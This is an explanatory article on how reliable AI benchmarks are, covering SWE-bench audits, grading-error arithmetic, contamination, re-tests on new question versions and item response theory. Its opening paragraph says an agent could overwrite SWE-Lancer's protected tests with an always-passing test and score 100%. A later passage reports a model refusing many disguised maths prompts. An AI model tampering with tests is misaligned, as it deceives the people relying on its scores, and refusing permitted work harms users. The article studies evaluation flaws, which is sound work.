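SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could then score 100% without doing any of the jobs by substituting a test that always passes. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. It therefore passed some programs that would fail on other arrays, which inflated the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

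Benchmark scores can also be too low. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Changes to those sites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. They also advise evaluators to look into odd results, such as an agent that fails easy tasks or passes only hard ones.

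### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, builds each task from a bug report and the code change that resolved it. An agent sees the report and the old code, but not the tests. It passes if its change satisfies the tests that accompanied the original fix and doesn't break existing functions. The original programmers wrote those tests to check one solution, so other valid solutions may fail. The tests also don't measure readability or fit with the rest of the project, which maintainers consider when they review code.

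In 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the 500 were still flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, which is more than Brand and Denain estimated.

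In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected valid solutions. For example, one task was to change the code-checking tool Pylint. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a working solution with a different name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one of the bugs, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

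OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. It had apparently recalled the parameter from the project's release notes, so flawed tests like this one can favor models that saw relevant material in training.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. Later that year, it audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30%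 of the tasks are broken.

By then the best pass rate on the public set had reached 80.3%. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% to 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the set on the lower count and 14.4% on the higher one. The tests for those tasks may have been lenient, or the model may have guessed the missing details or remembered the original code.

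OpenAI's two audits were better suited to finding tests that reject valid solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. The first covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it left out any task that models always pass because its tests are too lenient. In the second, the engineers found lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found this in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, conducted with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Lenient tests were among the most common problems. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time. Another task's tests would instead fail a correct program, because they required an "is not one of" check to behave like an "is one of" check.

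### How grading errors bias a score

Suppose System F really solves 70 of 100 coding tasks, and the tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones.

| System F | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70 correct solutions | 56 | 14 (false failures) |
| 30 wrong solutions | 3 (false passes) | 27 |

The published score is 59% instead of 70%. With *t* for the true success rate, *r* for the share of correct solutions that the tests reject and *a* for the share of wrong solutions that they accept,

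score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

An evaluator who has experts check a sample of solutions can estimate *r* and *a*, and then work backwards:

t = (score − a) ÷ (1 − r − a)

For System F, this gives (0.59 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 70%. The correction for guessing is the special case in which *r* is zero and *a* is 1/*c*.

If System G solves 60 of the same tasks, and the tests make errors at the same rates, its score is 52%. The two systems are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk from ten points to seven, so an evaluator would need about twice as many tasks to detect it.

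The order can change when the error rates differ between systems. Suppose System G often uses the same function names as the original programmers, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct solutions but 30% of System F's. System G scores 58% and System F 52%, although F solves more tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier researchers found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect code. Errors of this kind put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong place.

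False passes and false failures can also cancel out in the overall score. If a system solves half of 100 tasks and the tests are wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the score is a correct 50%, but ten individual results are wrong. These errors matter when predicting success on single tasks. Someone who knew exactly which tasks System F had really solved would disagree with the recorded result on 17 of the 100, so these perfect predictions would get a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.80. Some failures that look unpredictable may therefore be grading errors.

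### Whether flawed benchmarks still rank systems correctly

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks have often ranked models correctly even though their scores were unreliable. He writes that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. A ranking is often enough for researchers, who justify new methods largely by beating the best previous result, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes. The accounting office needs more, because a ranking doesn't show how often a system will fail or on which invoices.

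Hardt's view has some mathematical support. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider two binary classifiers and a test set in which each label is correct with probability *q* > 1/2. If the label errors are unrelated to the classifiers' errors, the expected gap between the two scores is 2*q* − 1 times the true gap. With 90% of labels correct, a ten-point lead shrinks to eight points on average, so the better classifier is still expected to score higher.

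They also prove that with a large enough budget for labels, the best way to identify the better classifier is to label as many items as possible once, rather than fewer items several times. The proof allows for some correlation between label errors and classifier errors, but not for label errors that systematically favor the worse classifier. Coding tests can come close to producing such errors. For example, a test that requires a particular function name will reject every solution without it, which favors any system that has seen the original code.

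The experimental support comes mainly from image classification. Salaudeen and Hardt built *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset similar in scale to ImageNet but with arbitrary, unrelated categories. They chose images by matching web captions to category names, without checking the labels by hand. The main ImageNet-era model designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that noisy labels don't necessarily change how models rank, at least when every model learns from the same data.

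Language models don't meet that condition, because each developer uses different training data. Hardt acknowledges that a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. He names two other threats to rankings: adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models, and language models used as graders are biased in their own favor.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how unequal preparation affects the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. After they gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's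 practice data, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. Between the two maths benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar result on those two benchmarks with a method that needs no practice data.

The largest of the 61 models had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the biggest current systems. The result is most useful to a company that plans to train a model further on its own data. A company that will use a model as released has to rely on the original rankings, in which two benchmarks disagreed about nearly one pair of models in four.

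## How scores and rankings hold up on new versions of a task

The 24 benchmarks in that comparison covered different tasks, so some models may have changed rank simply because they were better at some tasks than others. A more direct check is to test the same systems again on new questions for the same task. Suppose the accounting office tests Systems H and J on 100 invoices, and then on versions of the same invoices with different suppliers and amounts. The results can change in three ways.

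| Change | Example | What the first test still predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall but ranks hold | H drops from 90% to 80%, J from 80% to 70% | Which system is better |
| Ranks change | H drops from 90% to 70%, J from 80% to 75% | Neither the scores nor the better system |
| Answers flip but the average holds | H scores 90% both times, but misreads different invoices | The average, but not which invoices will fail |

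Flipped answers are easy to miss because they only show up when someone compares each question with its new version. If System H misreads ten invoices in the first test and ten different ones in the second, 20 results have changed but the score is still 90%. The office can't use the errors from the first test to decide which invoices to check.

### New test sets from 2019 to 2024

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took images from the same sources as the original designers and followed the same labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line fitted the results well:

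new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old images would therefore be expected to score about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 70% about 58%. The better model's lead grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. The *adaptivity gap* arises when developers tune their models to the old test, so that the score overstates accuracy on other images of the same kind. The *distribution gap* arises when the new images differ systematically from the old ones, for example by being harder. The remainder is sampling error, which was only about one point with 10,000 new images. Later models lost less than earlier ones, even though their developers had had longer to adapt to the test, which suggests that tuning did not cause the drop. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping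 only the easiest new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

A lower score on new questions is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the new questions are as easy as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care to match difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of the school maths benchmark GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people, asked to pick out the one new problem among five, were right 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

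The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on the old test, while the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Even models whose scores dropped could solve new problems. Microsoft's small Phi-2 dropped by 6% but got more than half of GSM1k right. Only the largest of Mistral's models showed no sign of overfitting to the old test. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had removed the test problems from the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

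*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, producing 50 matched tests of 100 problems. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical new set. Scores also varied between the new sets. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 points apart for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

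That variation is evidence that models get some problems right in one version and wrong in another. The models ran without random word choice, so only the new names and numbers could have changed the results. The best and worst of 50 random results typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a 12-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If the templates vary independently, roughly one problem in seven switches between right and wrong from one version to the next.

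Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower scores as a sign that language models don't really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models, using a mixed-effects model that gave each template its own difficulty. Scores changed significantly for only eight of the 20. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared under every alternative prompt format.

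This means that much of the published drop could be due to chance, prompt format or harder arithmetic rather than memorized questions. The other 12 models' scores may still have dropped, because a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points.

### Results on newer models

All the models in that re-test had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic and reports that every model's score fell. The re-test is still a reason to be cautious about small drops of this kind.

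In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues disguised problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed words, wrote the text in zigzags across a grid, or mixed in the words of a second problem. They told the model how to decode the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the changes well, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused to answer many of the disguised prompts. Open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average across the disguises, and by up to 100% on some of them.

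Few users write in zigzags, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in normal use. The test also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space, which penalizes models that use a lot of text to decode. A refusal is a different kind of failure from a mathematical error, and a buyer could not have predicted it from an AIME score.

Milder disguises have had smaller effects. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the names in the rules of games and found only a slight loss of accuracy. The loss was largest when the new names were ordinary dictionary words, perhaps because their usual meanings conflicted with the rules, and smallest when they were random strings. *INDUCTION* (2026) renamed the symbols in 30 logic problems. GPT-5.2 went from 20 correct answers to 22, and Gemini 3 went from 12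 to 10. Changes that small could be due to chance. More answers could also have changed than the totals show, because gains and losses cancel out.

For software tasks, *BenchChecker* (2026) compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores after removing contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. The gap shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. Models with higher published scores also lost less. *BenchChecker* concludes that newer models generalize better and that the benchmark still reflected real progress. Drops are therefore now small for strong models on familiar kinds of tasks but persist for weaker models and unusual formats.

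### How contamination inflates scores

Contamination rarely requires cheating. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that once a benchmark's tasks, solutions and results are public, they can end up in training data, prompt libraries or the material a system searches for answers. Developers can also adapt a system to a test by repeatedly checking their changes against it. An agent may find the answer while it is being tested, since the original fixes for many coding tasks are online. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), isolating the agent during the test can't undo exposure in training, which grows as a benchmark ages.

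A simple formula shows the effect on a score. Let *t* be the share of questions that a system can solve without having seen them, and *m* the share whose answers it has memorized. If the memorized questions are a random selection and the system always recalls them correctly,

score = t + m × (1 − t)

Memorizing 30% of the answers would raise a system's score from 40% to 58%, but from 90% to only 93%. The discrepancy in *BenchChecker* would therefore shrink if models had become better at fixing bugs, even if they had memorized just as many fixes, so the shrinkage doesn't show that developers have cleaned their training data.

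Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose System K solves 70% of questions and has memorized none of the public test, while System L has memorized 30% of the test and solves 60% of the rest. L scores 72% on the public test and beats K, but K will do better on new questions by ten points. Contamination harms predictions of single results even more, because a predictor built from L's public results may associate success with questions that have been online for years, which doesn't help predict results on new ones.

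### How to detect contamination

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs of what it contains. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tests three methods on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

They first searched the web for 513 questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained both much of the question's wording and the correct answer. A match shows that the question was available to copy, but not that a model trained on it. Their estimate that contamination added about four points to scores is not a measurement, because they calculated it by multiplying the 13.8% rate by the accuracy and a fixed factor of 0.4.

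They then reworded 100 questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new wording described key terms indirectly instead of naming them. But indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the test set-up.

The last method hid part of a question and asked the models to fill it in. The models reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word in 14.2% of cases. This is fairly good evidence of exposure, because knowing the subject doesn't reveal which wrong answers an examiner chose. They also supplied a missing word from the question in 47.4% of cases, but the rest of the sentence often makes such a word easy to guess. Reddy M and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, includes both kinds of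 success and partial matches, so it probably overstates the problem.

If a model's word probabilities are available, researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce the test questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K and found that models that gave its problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k. The Spearman rank correlation was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. The link is clear, but too loose for a user to work out from the probabilities how much to deduct from a particular model's score.

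Word-for-word copies of a solution are stronger evidence of memorization. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified tasks on which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reportedly reproduced the original fix exactly. A model can also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, so the absence of exact copies doesn't rule out memorization.

### Hidden, refreshed and generated tests

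Test designers can try to prevent contamination, for example by keeping the questions secret. Zhang and colleagues did not publish GSM1k, but they had to send its questions to companies' servers to test commercial models. They kept extra problems in reserve in case the set leaked.

Another approach is to keep adding questions that are newer than the models. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did worse on problems published after their training data ended. This comparison needs the same care as the ImageNet one, because the later problems may be harder. The benchmark also has to be updated constantly. LiveCodeBench Pro's last public set covers July to September 2025, so it cannot cleanly test a model trained on data from 2026. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks, but *Agentic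 Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* notes that checking new tasks by hand is too expensive to keep up, and that it is hard to guarantee their quality with automatic methods.

Generating questions from templates costs less than having people write them, and an evaluator can use each question once and discard it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that templates cover only a small part of the problems people could write, and a model that has learned a template's method can solve every version. A generator can also change the difficulty by accident, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

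None of these approaches makes the questions representative of real work or corrects faulty grading. Keeping a test secret can also make its faults harder to find, since outsiders can't audit it. OpenAI's engineers could count the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because they could read them.

NIST began a programme of secret tests in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organizations submit data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on *sequestered* data, which it keeps within its own systems. NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tests, and to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, all of which combine images and text:

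| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs misses against false alarms |

The programme launched with results from a single example model, so it can't yet show whether models rank differently on secret data than on public data. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. NIST hopes some generalization will be possible once it has many more datasets.

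### A competition with public and hidden scores

A contest for AI agents in late 2025 compared public and hidden rankings. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered to build agents for industrial maintenance jobs, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. All the agents used the same language model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, teams could change how the agent divided up a job. In the execution track, the plan was fixed and teams could change how the agent carried it out.

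Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios and could submit up to 50 times. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving other types of equipment.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public to hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

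In planning, scores fell by 11.3 points and the ranking stayed partly the same. In execution, the average score barely changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The team that led the public execution ranking dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

With only 13 teams, the 95% interval for the execution correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so it includes a moderate positive relationship. The scores are also coarse. One scenario is worth nine points, and a team with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 15 points on 11 independent scenarios. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test added independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, two tests of exactly the same kind would have an expected correlation of only about 0.3 (10² ÷ (10² + 15²)). The low correlation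 in execution may therefore reflect the small tests as much as the change of equipment.

The drop in planning also has more than one possible cause. The hidden scenarios may have been harder, and choosing each team's best public entry favors lucky entries, whose luck won't repeat on new scenarios. In Recht and colleagues' terms, the data can't separate the distribution gap from the adaptivity gap.

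Agent rankings can be far steadier when the tests are larger and the tasks don't change. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used selected tasks from eight benchmarks to predict agents' results on the full benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five ways of testing the predictions. Score predictions were much less stable. The share of variance they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the scaffold changed, and to 54% in another test.

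### Ranking systems by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, use the competition to argue for a different kind of leaderboard. They want to rank agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between ranks on the test and ranks on cases outside it. They propose three ways of measuring it:

- **Held-out scenarios.** Split a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in both parts, and see whether the ranking on one part predicts the ranking on the other. This is the mildest test.
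- **Transfer between subsets.** Rank agents on all but one type of equipment and test them on the type left out. For example, a ranking based mainly on chillers might have to predict the ranking on hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details. An agent that can do the job should do equally well on both versions.

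A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't be used directly to rank one agent above another. The proposal therefore includes a score for each agent *c*:

PV(c) = α × mean score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the outside tests. The spread is the range of the middle half of its scores on individual scenarios. Researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ so that the PV ranking on held-out scenarios best predicts the rankings on the two harder tests.

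The formula rewards stable results, even when a less stable system fails more predictably. System A, which reads every printed invoice and no handwritten ones, has the same mean and spread as System B, which fails at random. On a test with more handwriting, A would drop in the ranking, while B's success rate would stay the same. The formula would therefore tend to favor B, even though the office can tell in advance which invoices A will misread.

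Patel and colleagues commit to publishing their position as refuted if a controlled study fails to meet four conditions.

| Required result | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests | Ordinary rankings already carry over well |
| In at least 10% of splits, agents from the top three fall out of the top five | Recommendations based on the top three would not change |
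| Correlation above 0.2 between an agent's mean score and its variation on outside tests | High-scoring agents are not especially unstable |
| Overlap below 0.85 between the top ten by PV and the top ten by mean score | The new ranking gives the same advice as the old one |

Setting thresholds in advance makes the proposal easier to test, but some of them are easy to meet. Overlap is the number of agents in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists of ten that differ by one agent have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, which meets the condition. The first condition has the same weakness as the competition, because small tests produce low correlations even when the task hasn't changed. A fair study would compare each correlation with the one expected from sampling error alone. Even the planning result isn't clearly below the threshold, since its 95% interval extends to about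 0.85.

No such study has tested the proposal yet. Most of its evidence comes from 14 projects that extended the same industrial benchmark. In one, an agent's pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, but this doesn't show whether the ranking of competing agents would change. All three tests also stay within the benchmark, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in actual use, such as how often operators override an agent.

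### Rankings on different benchmarks

Rankings agree less across different benchmarks, where the tasks differ as well as the questions. *General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), cited by Patel and colleagues, found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 among six varied agent benchmarks. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of tasks rather than generalizing robustly.

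*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison makes MMLU look especially weak because the models were almost tied on it. It also pairs MMLU scores from before the models' final training with SWE-bench scores from the finished versions. Zhu's twelve-benchmark study found much better prediction, but it used the average of eleven benchmarks, not a single one.

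Model rankings seem to hold up much better when the tasks are similar. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, ranked models somewhat differently from three general benchmarks, with correlations of 0.67 for MMMU-Pro (academic questions with images), 0.59 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.44 for ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). But across 12 models, its spatial planning section had a correlation of 0.895 with the physical track of SpatialWorld, an interactive test of similar skills. A buyer who needs an agent for spatial planning therefore has reason to trust *AgentVQA*'s spatial planning results over those of a general benchmark, though 12 models leave the exact correlation uncertain and SpatialWorld is itself a test.

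## Models of ability and difficulty

Rankings may carry over better between similar tasks because those tasks draw on the same abilities. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, applies this idea by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, then using both to predict the chance of a correct answer. A percentage score alone isn't enough for this prediction, because 70% on an easy test reflects a different ability from 70% on a hard one.

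### The basic formulas

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL. A system with ability θ solves an instance of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

If a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. NIST estimates accuracy with mixed models that use the same log-odds rule.

The two-parameter model, or 2PL, adds a *discrimination* α for each instance:

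p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here, a question's discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. This is different from a predictor's discrimination, which AUROC measures.

Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and an instance has a discrimination of 1.5. If the difficulty is 0, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%. If the difficulty is 2, the chance is 18%. With a discrimination of 0.5, these chances would be 62% and 38%, so we would learn much less about the system from the result.

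One ability can't describe System A, which reads every printed invoice and no handwritten one. A multidimensional model gives each system several abilities, and gives each instance a weight, or *loading*, for each ability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − δ)))

If System A has an ability of 3 for print and −3 for handwriting, and α is 1 and δ is 0, it has a 95% chance of succeeding on an invoice that loads only on print and a 5% chance on one that loads only on handwriting. Its chance on an invoice with loadings of one half on each is 50%, because the formula lets a strength make up for a weakness. That estimate would be too high for a printed invoice with a handwritten total, because System A can't read the total however well it reads the rest.

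### How researchers estimate difficulty

Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by having a computer search for the values that make the recorded answers of many systems most probable. In the one-parameter model, the best-fitting difficulty for an instance is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. For example, suppose three systems have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and two of them solve an instance. A difficulty of −0.8 gives them chances of success of 45%, 69% and 86%, which add up to two. Three answers are far too few for a precise estimate, so researchers use dozens of systems or more.

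Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to 0. An ability of 1 then means one unit above the average of the systems tested. An instance that every system solves, or that none solves, has no finite difficulty.

An instance that no system has tried has no difficulty estimate. Even if the accounting office knows System A's abilities exactly, it can't use the formula to predict the result on tomorrow's invoice without a difficulty for that invoice. The office could average over the difficulties of past invoices, but then every new invoice would get the same probability of success. To tell new instances apart, researchers need another way to estimate difficulty, such as rating each instance against a rubric or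 timing how long people take to do it.

### Adaptive tests

Once the difficulties are known, an evaluator can estimate a new system's ability from few questions by choosing them well. A question that the system will almost certainly answer correctly reveals little. The usual measure of how much a question reveals is *Fisher information*, which in the two-parameter model is

information = α² × p × (1 − p)

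The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%, so the best questions have high discrimination and a difficulty close to the system's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this with HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark.

With a discrimination of 1.5, a question that the system has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.56 units of information, and one with a 99% chance provides 0.02. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is at best one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen questions of the first kind therefore give a standard error of about 0.3 at best, compared with about 1.7 for sixteen of the second kind.

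An adaptive test uses this rule in a loop:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the system's ability, such as the average of the pool. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) instead gives every system the same ten opening questions.
2. Ask the unused question with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate with the result.
4. Stop after a set number of questions, or once the uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold, as in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026).

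*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that Fisher information describes how useful a question is at one level of ability, so a question that separates average systems may be useless for separating the best ones.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns against using the share of correct answers on an adaptive test as the benchmark score. The test selects questions that each system has an even chance of solving, so strong and weak systems may both get about half of them right. The evaluator has to predict the score by averaging the estimated probabilities of a correct answer over the whole benchmark. A random sample of questions is less efficient, but its average is an unbiased estimate of the score even if the item response model is wrong.

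### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

Most adaptive tests aim to reproduce the score on one benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) set the harder goal of predicting a system's results on tasks it had not yet attempted. They built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which holds the answers of 65 language models to the same 109,564 instances from 163 tasks. The tasks come from 27 benchmarks and include exam questions, mathematics, programming and finance.

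Krumdick and colleagues repeated their experiment with 20 random splits of the language models. Each time, they used 55 models to estimate the properties of the instances and treated the other ten as new systems. They also split the tasks at random into observed and unseen tasks. Their method used a new system's answers on the observed tasks to predict its average accuracy on the unseen ones. They measured the error on 128 instances per task, without giving the method the new system's answers to those instances.

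One item response model has a general ability that affects performance on every question, and more specific abilities. Having several abilities makes the most informative question harder to define, because a question may reveal a lot about an ability that hardly matters for the tasks of interest. The method therefore picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions on those tasks.

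The mean absolute error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128, so most of the improvement came from the first few questions. Spreading the same number of questions over more tasks also improved the predictions.

Questions differ greatly in how many tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, they require. With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables from one reasoning benchmark used 60 times as many tokens as an MMLU question about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose questions by their information value per expected token, the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions expected to use the fewest tokens, regardless of their information value, worked much worse.

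They also tested the easier problem of predicting a system's average on one task from questions on the same task. The simplest method in the table takes the system's average so far and moves it towards the average of other systems.

| Mean absolute error on the same task | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted average | 8.5 points | 4.1 points |
| One-parameter model | 6.9 points | 3.5 points |
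| Two-parameter model, chosen questions | 5.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Several abilities, chosen questions | 5.5 points | 3.4 points |

The extra abilities made almost no difference here. An office that can run 128 questions on its own task would also gain less than a point from any of the item response models.

The error of under 7 points is for task averages, which the office can't use to decide which invoices to check. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that errors on individual instances may be a better test of a predictor, but chose task averages because they are easier to interpret. An error of that size can also be too large for choosing between two systems whose scores are five points apart.

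The unseen tasks were new only to the ten test systems. The other 55 systems had already answered every instance in them, which gave the method each instance's difficulty. A company with a private set of invoices would first have to run many systems on it, which would take far more tokens than the 22,000 needed to test one more system.

The main analysis also excludes *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, because they cost more and have extra settings to choose. Most of today's strongest systems work this way. Krumdick and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight observed and eight unseen tasks, and found no significant loss of accuracy when it reasoned at length. This is encouraging, but it covers only one system and a few tasks. Nearly all the tasks in WILD are short and have clear right answers, so the result may not apply to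 agents that work through many steps.

### The general factor and the choice of systems

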